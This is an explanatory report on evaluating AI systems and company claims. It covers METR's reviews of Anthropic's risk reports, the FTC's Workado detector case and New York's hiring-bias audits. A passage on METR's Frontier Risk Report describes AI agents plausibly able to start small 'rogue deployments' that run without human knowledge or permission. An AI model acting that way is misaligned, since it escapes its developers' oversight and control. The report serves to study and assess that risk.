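Besides these objections to the evidence, METR found two gaps in Anthropic's reasoning that a perfect survey would not have closed. First, Anthropic gave no argument for treating AI research as an early warning for other fields. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence, such as a comparison of models with human experts in each field. Second, and more seriously, Anthropic considered only full automation. If AI systems did all the programming, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction, progress could still speed up enormously, and the same dangers could follow.

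METR reached the following verdicts on the five claims it considered most important. They come from the updated review, in which METR assumes that Anthropic will correct its account of the survey.

| Anthropic's claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not at, or very close to, full automation of R&D in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
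| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not applicable | Uncertain |
| The risk of catastrophe from automated R&D by Opus 4.6 or a weaker Anthropic model is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Yes |
| The risk would also be very low if every developer had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |
| Anthropic will need a fuller report if it becomes less sure of the model's limits | Sufficient | Not applicable | Yes |

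METR accepted Anthropic's starting point and its conclusion, but not the reasoning that led from one to the other. If METR had assessed only the conclusion, it would have reported that it agreed with Anthropic.

### True, but not shown

In its summary, METR agreed that the risk was very low but found Anthropic's evidence "inadequate to establish this". Both findings can be correct, because a claim about a model can be true even if the company hasn't shown that it is. Evidence supports such a claim only to the extent that it would have looked different if the claim were false.

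Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, a reader thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. A survey with very coarse answers comes out reassuring 95 per cent of the time if the model is safe, but also 60 per cent of the time if it is dangerous. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, a reassuring survey lowers the chance of danger to

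(0.10 × 0.60) ÷ (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.95) ≈ 6.6 per cent.

The survey has barely helped. Suppose the reader also has independent evidence that would look reassuring 95 per cent of the time for a safe model but only 5 per cent of the time for a dangerous one. The chance of danger falls to about 0.4 per cent. This reader can reasonably agree with the company that the risk is low, although almost all of the reassurance came from the independent evidence.

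METR was in much the same position. Anthropic privately gave it further helpful information, including examples of the model's mistakes. But METR also relied substantially on its own measurements of how long a task the model could complete, and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without any credible report of it automating a dangerous field of research. With only the original report, METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion.

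The absence of such reports is some evidence that the model could not replace a researcher, because a great many people were using it and some of them would probably have noticed if it could. The evidence is not conclusive, since an organisation that had automated its research might well keep quiet about it. It was also unavailable in February, and a company cannot justify releasing a model by pointing to the uneventful months that followed.

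The finding about the evidence also matters for later models, because a company that reaches a true conclusion by a poor method will probably use the method again. A survey that cannot distinguish a 1 per cent chance from a 49 per cent one would give the same reassuring result for a considerably more capable model. METR recommended that Anthropic offer an answer such as "<1% chance" or let people write in any percentage, survey more of its staff, and word the questions more neutrally. It also suggested tracking measures that might give earlier warning, such as the company's spending on different inputs to AI research.

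### The 98 per cent detector

METR can criticise a company's claim but cannot penalise the company for it. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, can take action against false advertising. In 2025 it did so against Workado, an Arizona company that advertised that its AI-detection tool "can predict with 98.3% accuracy whether your content is human or AI-generated".

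According to the FTC's *Complaint*, Workado had not built the model behind the tool or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had made the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had trained it on research paper abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. Workado sold unlimited use for $49 a month, mostly to people who write advertisements and other ordinary prose, and also promoted the tool for detecting text from several AI programs besides ChatGPT.

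The figure of 98.3 per cent came from the students' tests on academic writing. They had also tested the model on other kinds of text and published those results:

| | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy that Workado advertised | 98.3% |
| Best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text | 74.5% |
| Share of AI-written non-academic text that the model recognised | 53.2% |

The 98.3 per cent figure was a real result for research abstracts. Workado's mistake was to apply it to marketing copy, even though the same students had published much worse results for non-academic text. NTIA argues that every organisation in the chain that produces an AI system should take responsibility for assuring its own part. Workado's part was to find out whether somebody else's model suited its customers.

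The FTC's own publicity needs checking too. When the FTC announced the case, it described 53 per cent as the tool's "accuracy rate" on general-purpose content, and an official compared the tool to a coin toss. But 53.2 per cent is only the share of AI-written texts that the model caught. Its overall accuracy was 74.5 per cent. If both figures came from the same test and half the texts were by people, the model must have been right about nearly 96 per cent of the human ones, since the average of 53.2 and 95.8 is 74.5. A coin toss would have been right about half of them. The comparison is fair for a customer who only wants to know whether a detector will catch AI-written copy, which is how the complaint uses it, but not for the tool's overall accuracy. The announcement also referred to "independent testing", although the testers, who were independent of Workado, were the students who had made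 the model. None of this excuses the advertisement, because 74.5 per cent is still far below the advertised 98.3 per cent.

The legal charge resembles METR's distinction between a true claim and a supported one. In *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025), the FTC alleges that the advertised accuracy was untrue or misleading, or that Workado lacked evidence for the figure when it advertised it. Under the last part of that charge, the FTC does not need to prove that a claim is false. An advertiser that guesses a figure correctly has still made an unsupported claim, even if later evidence confirms the figure.

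Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations. The FTC's *Decision and Order* of August 2025 allows it to make claims about how well its detectors work only if the claims are not misleading and it has competent and reliable evidence for them when it makes them. Workado must keep its test data and any documents explaining why the data suit the way customers will use the product. It also had to email its subscribers about the case. Each violation of a final order can cost up to $53,088, but Truth in Advertising, a group that monitors deceptive marketing, pointed out that the settlement itself did not require Workado to pay anything.

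Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to make Workado submit its detector for independent testing. The FTC declined. It agreed that independent tests can be part of the evidence for a claim, but thought the order already dealt adequately with Workado's conduct. The proposed order would have required Workado to describe its supporting evidence on its website, but the final order does not. Workado may therefore support a future claim with its own tests, and the order gives customers no right to see them.

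### Claims that are vague, modest or missing

The FTC acted against Workado because the company had made a numerical claim in its advertising. The email that the FTC told it to send to customers ends with the hope that they will "use the tool as a guide to further improve your writing". Nobody could test that sentence, and a company that advertised its product only in such terms would face little risk from a claims evaluation.

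Words such as "low" in a safety report can also be interpreted in different ways. Anthropic summarised its assessments of four dangers in phrases ranging from "very low" to "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Two reviewers could agree that the risk of a catastrophe is very low while one means a chance of 1 in 100 and the other means 1 in 10,000.

A claim can also be precise and true but too weak to be of much use. A model could fall well short of fully automating research and still transform its pace. METR noticed this because it asked whether the claim that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research was enough to support the conclusion. An evaluator who checked only whether the claim was true would have accepted it.

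The company also chooses which system its claims are about. Anthropic's argument covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models, so METR's review did too. When METR delivered the review to Anthropic on 27 April, Anthropic's staff had been using Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model, for two months. METR stated that its findings did not apply to that model.

Evaluators can't check claims that a company hasn't made. One group that wrote to the FTC about Workado also wanted the company to report how it handled the privacy, security and copyright of the texts customers submitted. Students and journalists might care about that as much as about accuracy, but the case was about an accuracy claim, and the FTC left the request out of the order. A company can also avoid criticism by saying nothing. METR found the miscounted answer because Anthropic had described its survey in public and shared the details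 in private. METR couldn't have found such an error if a competitor had published no argument.

Even so, the Workado case illustrates the advantage that NTIA saw in checking claims, which is that it can lead to a clear finding and a legal remedy. The FTC only had to compare the advertised figure with the evidence. It did not have to decide how accurate an AI detector should be, which would have been difficult without an agreed standard. The same comparison would work for any product whose maker advertises a number. The advantage is smaller when the claim is a judgement about risk. METR spent more than seven weeks on one short section of Anthropic's report, with access to internal documents, and was "uncertain" whether the model's limits were enough to make the risk low.

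## Judging a system against independent criteria

The FTC could act against Workado without deciding how accurate an AI detector ought to be. An evaluator who uses independent criteria, however, must decide what counts as good enough unless someone else already has.

### Where criteria come from

Some criteria come from statutes, which bind a company whether or not it agrees with them. But legislators usually write in general terms. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against discrimination at work, lets an employer defend a hiring practice that disproportionately excludes one group if it is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity". The law defines neither phrase, as the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel pointed out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). Regulators fill in the detail with rules and guidance.

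Standards bodies supply other criteria. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, publishes a framework for managing AI risks, and NTIA reports that many of the people who wrote to it wanted companies to use that framework to assess themselves. If no suitable law or standard exists, an evaluator can analyse what might go wrong and derive criteria from that.

Each of these sources has to specify four things: the property that matters, such as fairness between men and women; a measure of that property, which may be a number or a body of evidence; a pass mark; and who decides, including who applies the measure and who judges whether the criterion covers a given system.

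A measure and a pass mark can exist without each other, though people often treat them as one thing, as in "the 80 per cent rule". NTIA's question about whether a system has "mitigated risks to a sufficient degree" includes a pass mark of a sort but no measure. The group ForHumanity told NTIA that AI audits should stay as close as possible to yes-or-no questions, since auditors might be liable for false assurance, as they are in finance. An auditor can hardly answer yes or no about "a sufficient degree" without making a judgement that a court could later dispute. New York City's regulation of hiring software, by contrast, has a precise measure but no pass mark.

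### New York City's bias audits

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to use certain software in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish the results and tell candidates that it uses the software. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced the law since 5 July 2023. According to Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), no government had previously required bias audits of commercial software.

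The auditor first works out a selection rate for each group, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward. Suppose a tool advances 40 of 100 men and 24 of 80 women. The selection rates are 0.40 and 0.30. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate, so for women it is

0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 0.75.

Women advance at three-quarters of the men's rate. The auditor makes the same comparison for racial and ethnic groups, and for combinations of race and sex.

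The employer must then publish the 0.75 but may keep using the tool, as it could even if the ratio were 0.20. As Wright and colleagues explain, the law does not ban tools that disadvantage a group or specify how employers should fix them, although other laws against discrimination still apply. The city expected that once results were public, applicants could avoid employers with bad results and employers would look for fairer software.

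The choice of measure can matter as much as the pass mark. The same tool rejects 60 per cent of men and 70 per cent of women. If the city had told auditors to compare rejection rates, the ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.70, or about 0.86. With a pass mark of 0.80, the tool would fail on selection rates but pass on rejection rates, even though its decisions would be the same.

Auditors applying the city's formula also choose how to examine the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The rules allow an audit to leave out data from particular periods if the report discloses the choice. Two competent auditors could therefore publish different ratios for the same tool.

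### The federal four-fifths guideline

A 1978 federal guideline, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) voted to withdraw in December 2026, sets a threshold for the same kind of ratio. In the text published by the EEOC (2024), federal agencies generally treat a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of "adverse impact". Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, give the example of a tool that selects 67 per cent of Black applicants and 90 per cent of white ones. The ratio is 74 per cent, which is below the threshold, as is the ratio of 0.75 in the example above.

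The real guideline is less strict than the imaginary law in the earlier hiring example, which made 80 per cent a hard limit. Raghavan and Kim observe that many computer scientists nevertheless use the guideline to measure whether a tool complies with the law. An employer whose tool falls below 80 per cent can still justify using it with a study showing that the tool predicts job performance. A ratio below 80 per cent may also not count against the tool if it comes from a small sample and the difference between groups is not statistically significant. A higher ratio may count against the tool if the difference is significant both statistically and in practice.

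These exceptions matter in ordinary cases. With 100 men and 80 women, a tool that gave everyone the same chance would still produce a gap of ten percentage points or more about one time in six. If the tool had advanced two more women, the ratio would have risen from 0.75 to 0.81. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* (Roth, Bobko and Switzer, 2006) reports simulations in which the rule often signalled adverse impact even when the underlying groups did not differ. With large numbers, the rule can also miss a real difference. If a tool advances 4,000 of 10,000 men and 3,400 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.85, above the rule's threshold of 0.8, but chance cannot plausibly explain why 600 fewer women advanced.

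The federal agencies also normally apply the ratio to the whole hiring process first, whereas the city applies it to the software. Suppose that interviewers meet the 40 men and 24 women whom the software advanced, and the employer hires ten men and eight women. One in ten applicants of each sex gets a job, so the agencies would not usually go on to examine the software, but a New York auditor would still report a ratio of 0.75 for it.

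### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

Wright and colleagues studied how employers responded to the New York law in its first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker might, spending up to half an hour on each. The researchers checked what the students found and wrote to the employers to ask what the students had missed.

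| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice to applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Without | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. It covers a tool only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means that the employer relies on the tool's score alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could therefore use identical software and only one would need an audit. Each employer judges for itself whether the law applies, and outsiders cannot see how it weighs a score. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

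Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An employer with no audit on its website may not use such software, may have decided that its software is exempt, may have sent applicants a notice privately, or may be hiding a bad result. Researchers can count the employers that comply, but they cannot work out what share these are of all the employers the law covers. The sample also leans towards employers that hire Cornell graduates, so it may not be typical of employers such as warehouses or restaurants.

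The published results looked very good, with only 9 of 386 impact ratios below 0.80. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said that in their experience many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that line. Several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Wright and colleagues also knew of one employer that had taken down an audit showing ratios below 0.80 for two groups, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool in New York.

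Employers had a financial reason not to publish bad results. The researchers calculate that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.75 could help applicants or federal regulators bring a much more expensive case. The published ratios are what one would expect if employers had suppressed bad audits, though this doesn't prove that they did. The ratios are therefore poor evidence about hiring software in general, even if the auditors calculated every one correctly.

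Ratios for very small groups are unreliable, so the city allows an audit to omit groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data. Employers left out a fifth of the ratios for this reason, and most of those concerned indigenous applicants. As a result, a tool could treat these applicants badly for years without any audit showing it.

### The state checks the city

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. DCWP had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144*, from the hiring-software vendor Bryq,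 reports that the city identified no violations. The two accounts may differ because a potential problem is not a formal violation.

The difference between 17 and 1 is a finding about the city, and it does not show that any of the tools were biased. It also fits the difficulty Wright and colleagues described. DCWP had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) republished. An agency that waits for complaints will miss these cases, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations, and the city promised to adopt most of them, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

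### METR sets its own question

Unlike New York's auditors, METR had no formula to follow when it examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), so it chose the question itself. It asked whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, could start a "rogue deployment" inside one of these companies. METR uses the term for a group of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

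Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited reasoning that the models write out before they answer. The companies also supplied confidential information on what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast they were improving. METR tested these models and some public ones, and drew on system cards, other published research and an exercise in which testers looked for weaknesses from inside Anthropic. It wrote a private report for each company and then a public one covering all four. The companies took part voluntarily and could withhold confidential details.

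METR sorted its evidence under three headings that a detective might use:

- Means: what harmful actions could the agents carry out?
- Motive: might they attempt such actions?
- Opportunity: could an attempt succeed, given the company's safeguards?

A serious rogue deployment needs means, motive and opportunity, so a company can be safe if any one of them is missing. METR concluded that agents in early 2026 plausibly had all three for starting small rogue deployments, but did not have the means to make them highly robust.

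The headings help a reader see that this limited reassurance depends on the limits of what the agents could do. METR did not conclude that the agents lacked any motive, or that the safeguards would stop every attempt. It expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

Because METR wrote the question, it could ask all four companies the same one, regardless of how much each had published on the subject. METR also assessed companies instead of individual products, and its findings covered models the companies used internally, whether or not the public could buy them.

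But METR had to rely on judgement where a New York auditor divides one number by another. It did not reduce means, motive and opportunity to a score, and "plausibly", "small" and "highly robust" have no agreed numerical meaning. METR described how serious the danger was but did not state how much would be acceptable. Readers who disagree about whether a small rogue deployment is intolerable or a manageable nuisance could therefore all accept the finding.

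| | Local Law 144 | Federal guideline of 1978 | METR's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Property** | Fairness by sex and race | Fairness by sex and race | Safety from rogue deployments |
| **Measure** | Impact ratio of the tool | Ratio of selection rates, with allowance for sample size | Evidence of means, motive and opportunity |
| **Pass mark** | None | Four-fifths, as a rule of thumb | None |
| **Who decides** | The employer judges whether the law applies, and an auditor does the calculation | Federal agencies and courts | METR |

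### Criteria and contested values

A common objection to independent criteria is that they are independent only of the company. Somebody still has to decide what is fair or safe, and people disagree about that in ways no test can resolve.

The four-fifths guideline is an example. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school education or a passing score on an intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants, and neither had much to do with job performance. The Court ruled that Title VII prohibits such practices even if the employer did not intend to discriminate, and Congress added this kind of liability to the statute in 1991. On this view, a practice is unfair because of its effects.

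In its June 2026 opinion, the Office of Legal Counsel instead concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal effects without regard to the employer's likely intent. It also thought that they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid unequal results. It cited the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which threw out the results of a promotion exam because white firefighters had done better than others. The Supreme Court held in 2009 that this was itself unlawful discrimination.

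The EEOC followed in December with a final rule rescinding the guidelines, according to *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026) by SHRM, an association of personnel managers. The vote was 2–1, and Title VII itself still imposes liability for unequal effects, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. The National Law Review noted that the EEOC had said beforehand that the change would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines. An American employer's ratio of 0.75 could now matter to one agency and not to another.

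The objection is correct, but it also applies to company claims. A company that advertises agreement with experienced recruiters has decided that recruiters' past judgements are the right standard, and nobody outside the company had a say. Opponents of the four-fifths rule, by contrast, could read it, criticise it and eventually persuade officials to withdraw it.

The dispute also strengthens the case for New York's lack of a pass mark. The vote in Washington changed the consequences of a ratio of 0.75 but not the ratio itself, so people who disagree about the threshold can still use the same audit. But someone who thinks that only intent matters will see little reason to calculate the ratio.

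### Good scores from bad systems

A measure can also miss the property it is meant to represent. Suppose a hiring tool evaluates men's applications carefully and advances the best 40 of 100, but advances 40 of 100 women at random. The impact ratio is a perfect 1.0, yet the best-qualified man is certain to advance and the best-qualified woman has only a 40 per cent chance. The employer may later conclude from the women it hires that women are worse at the job.

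An evaluation can also miss failures that its criteria don't cover. The audits required by New York's Local Law 144 cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age. In 2023, the EEOC settled its first case of algorithmic hiring bias, which concerned software that automatically rejected older applicants. That software could have had excellent results in a Local Law 144 audit.

Evaluators can respond by using several measures. The federal guideline always combined the ratio with an allowance for sample size and a check on whether the tool predicted performance. Wright and colleagues would also compare the tool with the alternative. A ratio of 0.75 is disappointing if the employer's human recruiters achieve 0.95, but an improvement if they achieve 0.60. But New York's law does not require employers to report on their recruiters. Several measures give a fuller picture, but they can conflict, and then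 somebody has to weigh them. Evaluators therefore lose the yes-or-no answer that made a fixed criterion attractive.

### Preparing for the test

A company that knows the criterion can work to raise its score without improving the property the criterion is meant to measure. Wright and colleagues cite research showing this in other fields, including studies of scientists who adjust their analyses to reach statistical significance. Auditors can take part too. Researchers have found false pollution readings from outside auditors as well as from the firms they monitored.

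In New York, an employer can avoid scrutiny without changing the software, either by describing its hiring process in a way that takes the tool outside the law or by not publishing an unwelcome audit. Wright and colleagues would therefore require an audit of any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it. They would also put every audit in one public collection, where a missing report would be easier to notice.

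Aiming at the score can do good. If an employer raises its impact ratio by dropping a pointless requirement that excluded women, it has done what the law's supporters hoped for. Aiming at the score does harm when the score improves but the treatment of applicants does not. An evaluator can make that harder by publishing the measure and the pass mark but keeping the test cases secret, as examiners do with exam papers. Secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to judge the quality of the test cases, so someone independent has to inspect them.

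### Rules older than the systems

Written criteria also fall behind the technology. Federal agencies adopted the four-fifths guideline in 1978, with written tests and interviews in mind. New York City passed its law in late 2021 but didn't start enforcing it until July 2023, after two rounds of rule-making and two delays. An AI company can release several generations of a model in that time.

Legislators can reduce the problem by specifying the property in law and leaving the measure to a body that can revise it faster. The federal guideline similarly promised to consider new ways of validating a hiring test as psychologists came to accept them. Where no agreed standard exists yet, NTIA expects evaluators to weigh several factors and considers it critical that they disclose their scope and method so that readers can compare evaluations.

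METR's approach is the fastest to adapt because METR writes its own criteria and can change them whenever the systems change. But those changes could make its results difficult to compare. If a second report finds a greater danger of rogue deployments than the first, the agents may have become more dangerous, or METR may have changed what it meant by "robust". Readers will be able to tell which only if METR keeps part of the question fixed and explains whatever it alters.

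## One question evaluated both ways: AI speeding up research at Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents about how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. One was a claims evaluation, which reviewed what Anthropic had said in its August 2026 Risk Report. The other was METR's own assessment of the speed-up. Because the same organisation did both at the same company in the same months, the pair comes close to a controlled comparison of the two kinds of evaluation. The comparison is imperfect because the review concerned Anthropic's models as of 15 July, while the assessment described the company in October.

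The speed-up matters because models that help build better models could make progress compound, leaving people less time to notice and fix dangers. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy contains an early warning threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways of reaching it. Anthropic could build a model able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or its progress could double, so that one year brought as much improvement as two would have at the baseline rate. The baseline includes both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it ever sustained without such help. For the doubling to count, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration.

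### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public Risk Report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2", as Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic was comparing this with how fast the work would go without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic rated the risk of a catastrophe from automated research as "low". It had less evidence to go on than before, because its models had become too capable for its best task-based tests, according to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

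Anthropic also gave METR a less definite private version of the report. Brinsa describes a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of Anthropic's leading indicators, measures meant to give early notice of a change, implied a speed-up of 1.97. The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was literally true of that number, but a reader might easily imagine 1.3 or 1.5. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Anthropic had reason to word it this way because it suspected that its estimate was too high. But the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate, and the public version left out the company's own view that the true figure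 might be above 2.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the company had not crossed the threshold by July.

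In May, METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion about an earlier model but found the evidence for it inadequate. This time, METR also objected to how Anthropic had described its evidence to the public. Associated Press reporters Chan and Huamani (2026) wrote in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR found that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

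### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

For its own assessment, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes about fifteen interviews with employees and a review of internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR saw scores for unreleased models but did not ask for or receive access to run those models.

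The main measurement that METR could publish uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they had since March 2024, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also had to make assumptions, such as how the difficulty of the test questions is distributed, and other reasonable assumptions gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well, according to Brinsa. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this could be because the earlier figures had understated Anthropic's progress or because Anthropic's models are less closely tuned to the tests than its competitors' models are.

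Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic's scores jumped once, when the Mythos models arrived, and otherwise rose at the old rate. Someone who looked only at public models could still argue this. Including the unreleased models also raised the estimate to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic system card. METR could place these models on the same timeline by using the day each one became available to most employees.

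METR combined the scores with its other evidence and concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a speedup closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and not everyone on the team agreed with the central estimate. The conclusion covers only "well-specified tasks", which a computer program or a language model can grade. Progress on work without clear answers, such as deciding which research direction is worth a year's effort, may have been slower.

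### Faster researchers and faster progress

"AI is doubling the speed of research" can mean several things, and people at or near Anthropic have produced very different figures for them.

| Quantity | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code added per day | 8 times the 2021–2024 rate | Anthropic's count for the second quarter of 2026 |
| Employees' speed at their own work | About 12 times | Informal staff polls in October 2026 |
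| Progress in model capabilities | About 2 times the earlier rate | METR's judgement, for well-specified tasks |
| AI's share of the increase in progress | About 80 per cent | METR's guess |

The poll is weak evidence, because employees voted with emoji reactions in a chat program. The code count is stronger evidence but does not measure research directly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that the count implies coding agents alone have more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree with his modelling.

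Researchers' work can speed up far more than capabilities progress does, because it is only one input to that progress. Cotra (2026) explains this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* with a simple model in which capabilities improve through better software and more computing power for training. If each used to supply half of the progress, and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for total progress to double (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If software used to supply two-thirds, it has to improve 2.5 times as fast.

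Better software in turn requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, software progress rises with the square root of labour, so improving two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much effective labour. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner, so the requirement rises over time. Cotra's estimate, which is very uncertain, is about ten times as much. By the same model, if software used to supply half of the progress, doubling researchers' speed would raise the overall rate of progress by only about 20 per cent.

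Cotra notes that her figure is close to the 12 from the staff polls. This agreement adds little support for either figure, because hers comes from a deliberately simple model and staff answered the polls with emoji.

How much AI contributed to the faster progress is a separate question. METR was confident that the cause was not faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and one employee said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR guessed that by October AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Anthropic had given a broadly similar account in August. Zinner reports that the company was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed that AI had been a key factor in sustaining it.

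METR's 80 per cent is a share of the increase in speed. If the pace of progress has gone from 1 to 2 and AI supplied 80 per cent of the increase, Anthropic would have reached 1.2 without AI. AI has then multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. This calculation assumes that the causes add up, which they may not. But it shows that Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast as before even though AI alone had not yet doubled its speed.

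### What one document could find and the other could not

Only the review could show that Anthropic had been more reassuring in public than in private, because an evaluator measuring the pace of progress doesn't need to read the company's announcements. Someone who read only the assessment would learn that progress had roughly doubled, but not that Anthropic had given the public a milder account a few months earlier. Knowing about that discrepancy can help readers interpret the company's next report.

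The review covered only what Anthropic had chosen to discuss, and only the period of Anthropic's report. If Anthropic had published the private wording in full, METR would have had much less to criticise, but readers of the review would still have known nothing about October. The figure of 1.97 also came from Anthropic's own indicator, so it would be wrong if the indicator was badly designed. METR's assessment also used other measures, and its range of 1.1 to 2.9 suggests that the figure is not precise to two decimal places.

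The assessment also looked for anything that might stop progress from accelerating further. METR found no clear bottleneck, such as a shortage of data or computing power. But it found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human involvement, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". A review of the August report could have covered these subjects only as far as Anthropic had made claims about them.

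The review succeeded partly because METR did it as part of the larger assessment, with access to the private report and a lot of other internal data. A reviewer with only the public report would have read "not yet by a factor of 2" and could not have calculated 1.97.

### An outsider using the company's threshold

The assessment was more independent than the review, but not fully independent. METR chose its methods, decided which records and interviews to ask for, and controlled its conclusions. But the records were Anthropic's, and the company could refuse individual requests. During the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between improving capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.

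Anthropic also chose the standard for judging the result when it made a doubling the threshold in its own policy. If it had set the threshold at 1.5, METR's central estimate would have been well above it, and the same evidence would have looked much more alarming. Anthropic can also revise the policy, and the current version took effect in July 2026, the month the Risk Report's coverage ended. An evaluator with its own analysis of the danger might have chosen a different number or looked at something other than speed.

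Using the company's threshold also has an advantage, because Anthropic could hardly dismiss a finding about a doubling as irrelevant when its own policy sets that threshold.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from both documents, and METR had the right to say when Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that the material was confidential and could help other AI developers move faster.

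The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts for future models, according to Bot Mutiny. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, notes that METR's reasons for attributing most of the speed-up to AI are also missing.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its Responsible Scaling Officer, responded that he had reached many of the same conclusions as METR. In a post that Brinsa quotes, he agreed that AI was accelerating the company's work but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

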